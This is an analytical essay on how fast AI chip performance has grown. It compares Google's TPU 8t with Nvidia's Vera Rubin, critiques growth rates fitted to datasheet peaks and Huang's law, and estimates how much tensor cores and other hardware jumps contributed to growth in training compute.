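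Google advertises nearly three times the performance per pod for TPU 8t as for Ironwood, where a pod is a group of chips joined by fast links. An Ironwood pod reaches 42.5 million trillion operations per second (42.5 exaflops) in FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. A TPU 8t pod reaches 121 exaflops, but in FP4, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026). If TPU 8t runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, as Nvidia's recent GPUs do, its pod would reach about 60 exaflops in FP8, only 1.4 times Ironwood's figure, with 4% more chips.

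TPU 8t has slower memory than Ironwood. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists its bandwidth as 6.5 trillion bytes per second, against 7.4 trillion for Ironwood. By the roofline model, a program already limited by memory bandwidth would gain nothing from TPU 8t's higher peak computing rate unless it switched to a narrower number format. TPU 8i, the inference chip, has a lower peak rate than TPU 8t but a memory bandwidth of 8.6 trillion bytes per second, and it can hold three times as much data on the chip as Ironwood.

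The same problem affects Google's claim that its eighth-generation TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, because Google hasn't specified which number formats it compared. If it compared FP4 on the new chips with FP8 on Ironwood, the change of format alone could explain the doubling.

Google also describes Ironwood as nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first cloud TPU, the TPU v2, which customers could rent from 2018. Ironwood's usual rating is in FP8, and that format probably accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a gain of about 15 times over seven years. ITPro's figure of 29.3 trillion operations per second per watt for Ironwood is more likely the improvement over TPU v2, since a chip that efficient would draw only 157 watts at its rated speed.

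### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin system puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. A Rubin GPU has a peak FP4 speed of 35,000 trillion operations per second, 2.8 times that of TPU 8t, and a memory bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second, 3.4 times that of TPU 8t. These ratios don't measure efficiency, because a Rubin GPU combines two large chips and the companies haven't published comparable prices or power figures.

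Google leads when pods are compared instead of chips. Nvidia advertises 60 exaflops for a pod of 1,152 Rubin GPUs, about half of the 121 exaflops for Google's pod. That is 52,000 trillion operations per second per GPU, so Nvidia must be using its higher FP4 rating, which counts operations on zeros that the chip skips. At the lower rating of 35,000 trillion, the pod would total 40 exaflops. However, Google's pod has 9,600 chips, more than eight times as many as Nvidia's, and a customer can connect several pods of either kind.

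Nvidia also claims that Rubin has up to four times the training performance of Blackwell. In MLPerf, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast on 256 Rubin GPUs as on 256 GPUs in GB200, the first Blackwell system. With 72 GPUs of each type, it trained Llama 3.1 8B 1.9 times as fast. Both gains are below Nvidia's maximum, even though CoreWeave rents out these systems and so has reason to advertise large gains.

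A benchmark result now supports the claim of ten times the inference per watt. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives these figures for Kimi K3, a large language model. The Rubin result is provisional.

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests handled at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
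| Tokens per second, each user | 56 | 50 |
| Wait for the first token (90th percentile) | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

Rubin's 11-fold lead per kilowatt depends heavily on the required response speed. Nvidia compared the systems at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, GB300 handled only one request per GPU, so each read of the model's weights from memory served very few users. Rubin handled 32 requests per GPU. With a lower minimum speed, GB300 could probably have used larger batches and narrowed the gap. As with Google's 7-millisecond limit, the full advantage applies only to services that need such fast responses.

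### Electricity and carbon in Google's data centres

Data from working data centres cover old chips, idle machines and cooling, which benchmarks mostly leave out. Vahdat reports that Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years ago, a doubling every 1.9 years. He credits hardware and software together and doesn't explain how Google measures computing power, so narrower number formats may account for some of this gain too.

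In 2025 Google's engineers published a study of the greenhouse gas emissions of five types of TPU, from raw materials to disposal. Emissions per operation fell to a third between TPU v4i, an inference chip from 2020, and Trillium. Electricity caused more than 70% of a chip's lifetime emissions, so most of the improvement had to come from using less energy per operation. This threefold gain took about four years and was well short of the tenfold gains that people associate with a new type of chip. All five chips were TPUs, so the study measures only the progress made after the move to matrix hardware.

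Google also reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for host CPUs, idle machines and cooling. A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much. Google attributed a factor of 23 to improvements in its models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping its machines busier. Together these account for a factor of about 32, so new chips can explain almost none of the reduction.

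## Statistical trends in chip specifications

Researchers who want a single growth rate for AI hardware usually calculate it from datasheets, because nearly every chip has one and no benchmark covers all the chips released since 2007. Their estimates of annual growth in peak GPU speed range from 23% to 138%. A tenfold gain takes 11 years at the lower rate and less than three years at the higher rate.

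### Fitting a line to a list of chips

Something that grows by the same percentage every year follows an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm follows a straight line. At 28% a year, for example, the natural logarithm rises by 0.247 every year. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of each chip's peak speed against its release date and find the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If that line rises by *β* a year, then:

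yearly growth = e^*β* − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ *β*

A slope of 0.484 gives growth of 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years.

Each chip is one point on the graph, no matter how many the manufacturer sold, so the slope depends on which chips are on the list. The method also assumes a constant growth rate. The confidence intervals often published with these rates mostly reflect how widely the chips scatter around the line, so they can be narrow even if the growth came in jumps.

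### Epoch AI's separate trends

In 2022 Epoch AI fitted such lines to 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. FP32 speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.5 years, and speed alone grew at about the same rate. Bergal (2019) had estimated that speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 but every 1.8 years for combined multiply-adds in FP16. Epoch AI distrusted the FP16 result because it was based on only nine data points. Its own FP16 figures, for 91 GPUs, gave a doubling time of 2.3 years, though the data were consistent with anything from 1.7 to 3.6 years. Because this was not clearly different from the FP32 trend, the study concentrated on FP32.

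Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on the study, later thought it might have misled people, though he still considered it accurate in a narrow technical sense. FP32 is the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it leaves out tensor cores and narrower formats, and he wrote that the team had known this at the time. The study had convinced him that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought, but he now believes effective computing power is probably growing faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

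A follow-up study in 2023 covered 47 chips used for machine learning and treated tensor cores as a separate gain on top of the FP32 trend. Only seven to ten chips had figures for each of the main new formats, too few for a trend line. Epoch AI instead divided each chip's speed in a new format by the same chip's FP32 speed and took the average. Its newer figures compare whole trends:

| Tensor-core format | Average gain over FP32 (2023) | Newer figure | H100 alone (2023) |
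|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5× | 6× | 7× |
| FP16 | 8× | 11× | 15× |
| INT8 | 13× | 13× | 30× |

The 2023 study equates these gains, along with an 18-fold gain for 4-bit integers, with three to nine years of ordinary progress. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, they would equal five to ten years. Epoch AI now credits the new formats and tensor cores with about half of the overall improvement since the formats appeared. This half must be measured on a logarithmic scale, so if the formats and tensor cores contributed a factor of 11, everything else contributed about another factor of 11.

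The newer figures also include a 59-fold gain for the H100 in INT8 over FP32. The underlying data list 2,000 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 67 trillion in FP32, a 30-fold gain, which is the right figure for an ordinary network. The 59 almost certainly comes from Nvidia's rating with sparsity, which includes skipped operations. That rating is 3,958 trillion, twice the 1,979 trillion without sparsity and 59 times the FP32 rate.

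Epoch AI's dataset has since grown to over 180 accelerators. It shows FP16 speed growing by 36% a year, excluding the extra gain from tensor cores. Estimates of FP32 growth have varied as the dataset changed. The 2023 doubling time of 2.3 years corresponds to 35% a year, *Introducing Epoch AI's machine learning hardware database* gives around 20% for raw operations per second, and a later comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues cites 28%.

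The FP16 trend also partly reflects tensor cores. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations per second, the speed of its ordinary cores, but the B200 at 2,200 trillion, the speed of its tensor cores. The B200 therefore looks 17 times as fast as the H100, although its tensor cores are only 2.2 times as fast. The FP16 list also uses the matrix-unit speed for AMD's MI300X. Such entries probably raise the 36% figure.

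### One pooled trend

Del Sozzo and colleagues followed 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. For each chip they used the fastest hardware available in a format, meaning tensor cores if the chip had them and ordinary cores if not. They found much faster growth:

| Growth per year | Epoch AI's trends | Pooled trends |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 36% | 62% |
| FP32 speed | 28% | 51% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 30% | 41% |
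| FP32 speed per dollar | 30% | 31% |

Counting sparsity would add about ten percentage points to both pooled rates for speed. The rates are also higher for the fastest GPU of each year, at 69% in FP16 and 58% in FP32.

The main argument for pooling is that ordinary cores and tensor cores compete for the same space on a chip. If Nvidia shrinks one to enlarge the other, a trend for either one alone is misleading. Nvidia did this with the B300, which has far less FP64 hardware than earlier chips. INT8 performance also fell, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 160 trillion on its successor, Blackwell Ultra, according to Epoch AI. A trend for INT8 alone would make Nvidia's hardware look 28 times slower.

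The argument for keeping 16-bit and 32-bit trends separate is that the two kinds of operation are different amounts of work, and the pooled trends mix them. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their FP32 speeds in place of FP16 speeds for those years. This is reasonable for measuring what users gained, since older chips had to run FP16 programs on FP32 hardware. The pooled FP32 trend is harder to defend, because from 2020 it counts the less precise TF32 as FP32.

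The two sets of trends also cover different chips. Epoch AI includes gaming cards, graphics workstations and accelerators from many companies. One entry is Nvidia's Quadro P600 of 2017, which is slower in FP32 than the GTX 580 of 2010. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a list gives seldom-used chips too much weight, and restrict theirs to the kind of GPU that does most AI work. But they also count every model once, including 16 models from Nvidia's Ampere generation, some of which must have sold far less than the A100.

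Epoch AI's own data suggest that the gain from tensor cores has not been a fixed multiple:

| GPU | FP32, ordinary cores (trillion operations per second) | FP16, tensor cores (trillion operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 125 | 8× |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16× |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 | 15× |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 80 | 2,500 | 31× |

An average of 8 or 11 does not show this rise. Multiplying the FP32 trend by a constant 8 gives the right figure for the V100 but only a quarter of the correct one for Blackwell Ultra, so the pooled trend is better on this point.

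### What one jump does to a fitted line

Pooling has a different problem, because it fits a constant rate to growth that includes a jump. Suppose that chips improve by 28% a year for 18 years, and that halfway through, a new kind of unit makes them ten times as fast overnight. With evenly spaced data, the measured rate depends on the method and the dates:

| Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| First and last chip, 18 years | 45% |
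| Fitted line, 18 years | 55% |
| Fitted line, 8 years centred on the jump | 97% |
| Fitted line, any period entirely before or after the jump | 28% |

Calculating growth from only the first and last chips spreads the tenfold jump evenly over the 18 years. The jump adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the logarithm, which is 0.128 a year. Adding the 0.247 a year from ordinary growth gives 0.375, which corresponds to growth of 45% a year.

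A fitted line rises more steeply because every chip before the jump pulls its left end down and every chip after the jump pulls its right end up. For a jump that comes a fraction *p* of the way through a period of *T* years, the slope is:

*β* = ln 1.28 + 6*p*(1 − *p*) × ln 10 ÷ *T*

If the jump comes in the middle of the period, 6*p*(1 − *p*) is 1.5, so the jump counts one and a half times as much as it does in a rate calculated from the end points alone. If it comes a tenth of the way through, the factor is only 0.54 and the fitted rate falls to 37%. The shorter the period around the jump, the higher the fitted rate. The chips in this example grow at 28% in every year but one, and in no year do they grow at the fitted rates of 37%, 45%, 55% or 97%.

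Real GPUs show a similar pattern. The rates below come from four chips in Epoch AI's data. The last column uses FP32 speed for chips without tensor cores and tensor-core FP16 speed for chips with them.

| Period | FP32, ordinary cores | Switching to tensor cores in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 280 to P100 (2008–2016) | 44% a year | 44% a year |
| P100 to V100 (2016–2017) | 1.5× in total | 11.8× in total |
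| V100 to Blackwell Ultra (2017–2025) | 22% a year | 44% a year |
| Whole period (2008–2025) | 33% a year | 62% a year |

The 62% growth rate for the whole period equals the pooled FP16 rate, but it includes a roughly twelvefold jump in 2017. The rate was 44% both before and after that jump. The exact match between these two rates is partly luck, since they come from only four chips, one of them a gaming card. The rate since 2017 also includes the gain from selling two chips as one GPU, and would be about 33% without it. Still, these figures suggest that 62% considerably overstates the usual pace of progress.

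The growth rate of FP32 performance fell by half after 2017, when Nvidia began putting tensor cores on its chips. A single rate of 33% does not show this slowdown. For users who train networks in FP16, the most accurate short description is a growth rate of about 44% plus one large jump.

AMD made the same jump later, in 2020, when it added matrix units to its GPUs. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's best, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, but by 2025 AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. If Nvidia's speed grew by 44% a year over those eight years, AMD's must have grown by nearly 80% a year. Much of the difference comes from the choice of dates, because AMD's jump falls within the period and Nvidia's falls just before it.

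Del Sozzo and colleagues don't expect the growth rates they report to last. They think much of the growth came from short-term solutions, such as narrower number formats and joining several chips together, and that the returns from these may soon diminish.

### Huang's law and a much lower estimate

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives the highest rate. The magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name, according to Merritt, and a Wall Street Journal column popularized it. The law has several versions, including an early one of a 25-fold gain every five years, or 90% a year. At the Computex trade show in 2024, Huang presented a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years, from the P100 to the Blackwell generation.

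That comparison is between 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity, an increase by a factor of 1,053, or about 138% a year. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) attributes a factor of four to the narrower format, which leaves a factor of 263. The other adjustments below use the factors for sparsity, paired chips and tensor cores from earlier sections.

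| What the comparison counts | Gain in eight years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as Nvidia does | 1,053× | 138% |
| The same number format throughout | 263× | 101% |
| Also no credit for skipped zeros | 132× | 84% |
| Also only one of Blackwell's two chips | 66× | 69% |
| Also no switch from ordinary to tensor cores | 16× | 42% |

The first three adjustments remove differences that make the numbers less comparable, while the last removes a real but one-time improvement. The starting date also matters, because 2016 was the last year before tensor cores. Epoch AI had already found in 2022 that the early version of Huang's law greatly overstated the trend across all the GPUs in its dataset since 2006.

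Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise Huang's law for being based on only five GPUs or generations. They object most to using it for predictions, because the number of bits can't keep falling. Another fourfold cut, like the one from 16 bits to 4, would leave a single bit.

At the other extreme, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, an economic study of AI and productivity, that GPU speed grew 23% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that this figure covers GPUs of every class, including those for laptops and desktops, uses FP32 speeds, and omits tensor cores. The rate is plausible for graphics hardware in general but less suited to AI, where tensor cores do most of the computation. Hobbhahn was also troubled by the omission of tensor cores.

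### Performance per dollar

The estimates agree much better when adjusted for price. Release prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 15% a year, so the pooled 62% annual growth in FP16 speed falls to 41% per dollar (1.62 ÷ 1.15 = 1.41). Part of the growth in speed came from larger, more expensive chips.

Even Huang's law implies a similar rate after adjusting for price. The Next Platform estimates that GPU prices rose 7.5-fold over the same eight years, so the 132-fold gain in FP16 performance becomes a gain of about 18-fold per dollar, or 43% a year. For FP32, Baily and colleagues report that the cost of a given speed fell by about 24% a year. Depending on how they calculated that percentage, a dollar bought between 24% and 32% more speed each year, which is close to the 30% and 31% in the table above.

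The remaining gap in FP16 could come from the choice of chips or from the treatment of tensor cores. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on data-centre GPUs but calculates the cost per unit of speed from each GPU's full FP16 speed, including matrix units. That cost falls by 30% a year, which means 43% more speed per dollar each year (1 ÷ 0.7), closer to the pooled 41% than to Epoch AI's 30%. The treatment of tensor cores therefore seems to explain most of the gap, although restricting the data to data-centre GPUs may have contributed.

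The prices behind the two estimates are not quite comparable. Epoch AI's 30% estimate uses one eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server, corrected for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the price of the GPU alone, in the dollars of its release year. Correcting for general inflation of 2% to 3% a year would raise their 41% to about 44%.

Jumps also affect these rates. The prices below are from The Next Platform, except the B200's, which is from *To Store or To Regenerate?*.

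| GPU | Approximate price | FP16 peak (trillion operations per second) | Dollars per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | $5,000 | 21 | 236 |
| V100 (2017) | $10,000 | 125 | 80 |
| A100 (2020) | $15,000 | 312 | 48 |
| H100 (2022) | $25,000–30,000 | 989 | 25–30 |
| B200 (2024) | $40,000 | 2,250 | 18 |

Speed per dollar grew by 38% a year over the eight years from the P100 to the B200, but by only 25% a year from the V100 to the B200. The 13-percentage-point difference is due to the jump from the P100 to the V100. The V100 was six times as fast in FP16 and cost twice as much, so speed per dollar tripled.

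Epoch AI has also published a measure that avoids some of these problems. It adds up the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them, so popular chips count for more. It also multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so the result doesn't change if a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

By this measure, a fitted line shows performance per dollar growing by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell GPUs. It rose from 0.56 to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in two and three-quarter years, a factor of 2.5. The fitted rate is nine percentage points higher than the 40% a year between those end points, much as in the example with one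 jump. Its 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66%, does not reflect the near-zero growth in half the period.

This measure favors Google's chips over Nvidia's. Google's sixth-generation TPU delivers 5.9 times as much per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 only 2.3 times as much. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses the price that customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, while for Google's it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. A customer renting TPUs from Google would see a smaller advantage.

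Performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar because rated power rose more slowly than prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 performance per watt rose 55% a year for Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports a rate of 40% for leading GPUs and TPUs. The rate is again lowest for the ordinary cores alone, whose FP32 performance per watt doubled every three years in the 2023 study, equal to 26% a year.

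### Peak speeds, missing prices and missing CPUs

All of these trends use peak speeds from datasheets. Nvidia calculates its peaks at the boost clock, a speed that a GPU can keep up only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Using peak speeds can affect the growth rates, because real programs don't reach the same share of the peak on every chip. In the tests on the V100, for example, ordinary cores came closer to their peak than tensor cores did.

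Programs limited by memory bandwidth have generally gained less than these trends suggest, because bandwidth has grown by only 23% a year on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That growth was uneven. Nvidia's move to High Bandwidth Memory in 2016 more than doubled bandwidth, from 333 billion bytes per second on the best GPU of the previous generation to 732 billion.

The peak speeds on datasheets can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total peak computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure draws on measurements of inference performance. Each unit of peak speed therefore delivered nearly 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier.

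Price data are less reliable than speed data. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top data-centre GPUs, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to exclude about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar calculations. Epoch AI records list prices, which don't include bulk discounts. If discounts have grown or shrunk, the per-dollar growth rates are wrong by an unknown amount. The missing prices may also bias the sample, because the 2022 study found that GPUs with a known price tended to be faster than those without one.

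The largest omission is the CPU. Epoch AI excludes CPUs from its dataset, and the pooled trends begin with an Nvidia GPU from 2007, so none of these studies can show the move from CPUs to GPUs, the first big hardware transition in deep learning. Careful comparisons from around 2010 suggest that this move brought a roughly 4- to 12-fold gain for matrix multiplication. For a user who began with a CPU, even a fivefold gain spread over 18 years would raise average growth from 62% to about 77% a year.

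The size of the jump from CPUs to GPUs also depends on when someone switched. The Next Platform estimates that CPU throughput typically grows four- to fivefold in eight years, while the throughput of Nvidia's GPUs grew 263-fold over such a period, not counting the change of number format. A user who stayed with CPUs until 2024 would have made a far larger jump than one who switched in 2012, but most of it would have been progress that GPU users already had.

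## Hardware jumps in the growth of training compute and in forecasts

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. For the largest language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Chips have improved far more slowly, so most of the growth must have come from other sources. People still use such growth curves to forecast AI, and the curves can obscure a one-time hardware gain just as a list of chips can.

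### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The best-known curve of growth in training compute comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute". AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took 300,000 times as many operations to train as AlexNet had five years earlier. Training compute had therefore doubled about 18 times, or once every 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

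OpenAI divided the history into four periods, mostly by hardware. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 1,000 trillion operations per second.

| Period | Typical hardware | Petaflop/s-days per run |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon | |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs of 1–2 trillion operations per second | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs of 5–10 trillion operations per second | 0.1–10 |
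| 2016–2017 | TPUs, faster links, and methods that divide the work among many more chips | about 1,900 for AlphaGo Zero |

Between the second and third periods, the number of chips rose about tenfold and the speed of each chip about fivefold. OpenAI attributed some of the growth in training compute to GPUs and TPUs, but thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

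### Carey and Garfinkel on whether it could last

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million, and the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. With compute growing about tenfold a year, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company prepared to spend $20 billion on one run would hit its limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government prepared to spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, after five to six. (Carey's formula mixes up years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year, so all these periods should be 7% to 8% shorter.)

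Carey also estimated that if a hardware breakthrough made computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of ordinary progress, the trend could continue for only another three to four years. By the same arithmetic, the 15-fold difference between the H100's tensor cores in FP16 and its ordinary cores in FP32 is enough for a little over one year of tenfold growth, or 1.7 years of fivefold growth.

Carey's price data were for chips in general. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply to Carey, conceded this in its comments and expected AI chips to improve faster for a while. The range still held. FP16 speed per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has grown by about 41% a year, or tenfold every 6.7 years.

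OpenAI had presented its curve as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the same data more naturally supported the opposite conclusion. If computing power had grown faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth was less sustainable. In other fields, such as drug development, people treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign for future progress. The 2019 reply objected that this argument assumes we can measure AI's capabilities well. If we can't, the unexpectedly fast growth in compute could also mean that the systems were more capable than they looked.

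Growth fell below this pace almost as soon as OpenAI published it, years before Carey's limits. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. By 2022 Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET had argued that the rate could not last, partly because training was expensive and AI chips were in limited supply. Had the 3.4-month doubling continued, training the largest model of mid-2025 would have taken about 3 × 10³¹ operations. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list, for the language model Grok 4 released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶, less than a fifty-thousandth as many.

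Garfinkel was therefore right that the growth in training compute was fragile, but AI progress didn't slow when that growth did. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

### What a larger dataset shows

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems, where OpenAI's original trend had rested on 15. They found three trends:

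| Trend | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952–2010 | 21 months | 17–29 months |
| Regular models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The large-scale models, which begin with an early version of AlphaGo, used about two orders of magnitude more training compute than the others. OpenAI's trend line ran from AlexNet in the regular group to AlphaGo Zero in the large-scale group, so it was steeper than the trend in either group. A jump in chip performance steepens a fitted line in the same way, but this jump came mainly from bigger budgets. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident in the distinction between the two groups, because they first sorted the models by intuition and found a statistical rule for it afterwards.

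The move from CPUs to GPUs produced no visible jump in the level of training compute. The growth rate did change sharply around 2010, and starting the modern period in 2012 instead hardly affects the results. Switching to GPUs gave each researcher a one-time gain, but researchers switched at different times and then kept adding more GPUs.

Tensor cores and TPUs didn't visibly speed up the growth of training compute either. In 2024 Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models at any time had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but only 4.2-fold a year after about 2018, when matrix hardware was spreading. It tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could expand quickly by using more ordinary GPUs, but that beyond about 10²² operations they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Without matrix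 hardware, growth would presumably have slowed more.

The estimate of 4.2-fold growth a year after 2018 excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold a year. Two unusual programs can therefore change the estimate as much as some hardware improvements do.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

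For the period since 2018, Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute into its parts:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Faster chips account for the smallest share. Rising utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

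The starting year matters for only one of the three, chip speed, which grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold if the period begins in 2017. Epoch AI doesn't say why, but Nvidia's best GPU went from ordinary cores to tensor cores that year, and the earlier start probably includes part of that jump.

Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year while compute rises fivefold, so a dollar must buy about 1.43 times as much compute each year. This rough estimate is very close to the 41% annual growth in GPU speed per dollar. Higher spending therefore explains far more of the growth in training compute than the gain in compute per dollar does.

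Gains from longer training are also limited. Run lengths for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, though developers could respond by using more chips.

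### From AlexNet to Llama 3.1

A single pair of models shows how much the tensor-core step contributed. Total compute is the product of four things:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, based on five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second per card, and an assumed utilisation of 33%. It also counted the operations directly, multiplying 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the dataset, 0.75 billion multiply-accumulates per image, two operations per multiply-accumulate, and a factor of three for working backwards through the network as well as forwards. The direct count gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷, so the assumed utilisation was about right.

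Llama 3.1 405B is a good choice for the recent model because Meta published unusually full details. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a utilisation of 38% to 43% in BF16. The run used 16,384 H100 GPUs, a figure Rahman also gives in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken 68 days.

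| Factor | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Growth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192× | 50% |
| FP32 speed, ordinary cores (trillion operations per second) | 1.58 | 67 | 42× | 21% |
| Switch to 16-bit tensor cores | none | from 67 to 989 | 15× | 15% |
| Utilisation | 33% | 40% | 1.2× | 1% |
| Duration | 5.5 days | 68 days | 12× | 14% |
| Total operations | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 77 million× | |

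The training duration is the least reliable input. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for the model, which is equivalent to 78 days on the whole cluster. Using that longer duration would put utilisation at about 35%. It would also move a little of the growth from the utilisation row to the duration row, leaving the total unchanged.

Training compute grew about 4.7-fold a year between these two models. Without the 15-fold tensor-core step, and with everything else the same, it would have grown 3.7-fold a year, doubling every 6.4 months instead of every 5.4. So the largest single hardware jump of the period makes only a modest difference to the growth curve people usually quote.

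The assumption that everything else stays the same is unrealistic, because the factors being multiplied are not independent. Meta's decision to buy 16,384 chips depended on what each chip could do. To finish in 68 days on the H100's ordinary cores, Meta would have needed about 242,000 GPUs, which at $25,000 to $30,000 each would have cost $6 billion to $7 billion instead of $400 million to $500 million. Meta would almost certainly have trained a smaller model, and perhaps fewer companies would have competed at all.

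Hardware's share of the growth is larger when measured with a newer chip. Blackwell Ultra's ordinary cores reach about 80 trillion FP32 operations per second, 51 times as many as AlexNet's card, and its tensor cores, using 16-bit formats, are 31 times as fast as its ordinary cores are in FP32. The combined gain is nearly 1,600-fold, compared with 626-fold for the H100. But Blackwell Ultra is two chips sold as one, so a factor of two in that gain should be counted as growth in the number of chips.

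All of these figures exclude the move from CPUs to GPUs, because AlexNet already ran on GPUs. Starting from an efficiently used desktop CPU, about a thirteenth as fast as a GTX 580, would raise the total from 77 million to about a billion.

### The falling price of a benchmark score

Hardware also gets credit for the steep fall in the price of a given level of AI performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold fall that is well above the average rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They also warned that much of the progress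 on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models, so scores alone exaggerate how much performance a dollar buys.

Chips can explain only a small part of this. Performance per dollar, averaged over all AI chips sold, has grown by 49% a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that equals about 16% of a 13-fold fall, and 17% to 25% of the fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The rest comes from smaller and better-trained models, better serving software, and competition between sellers.

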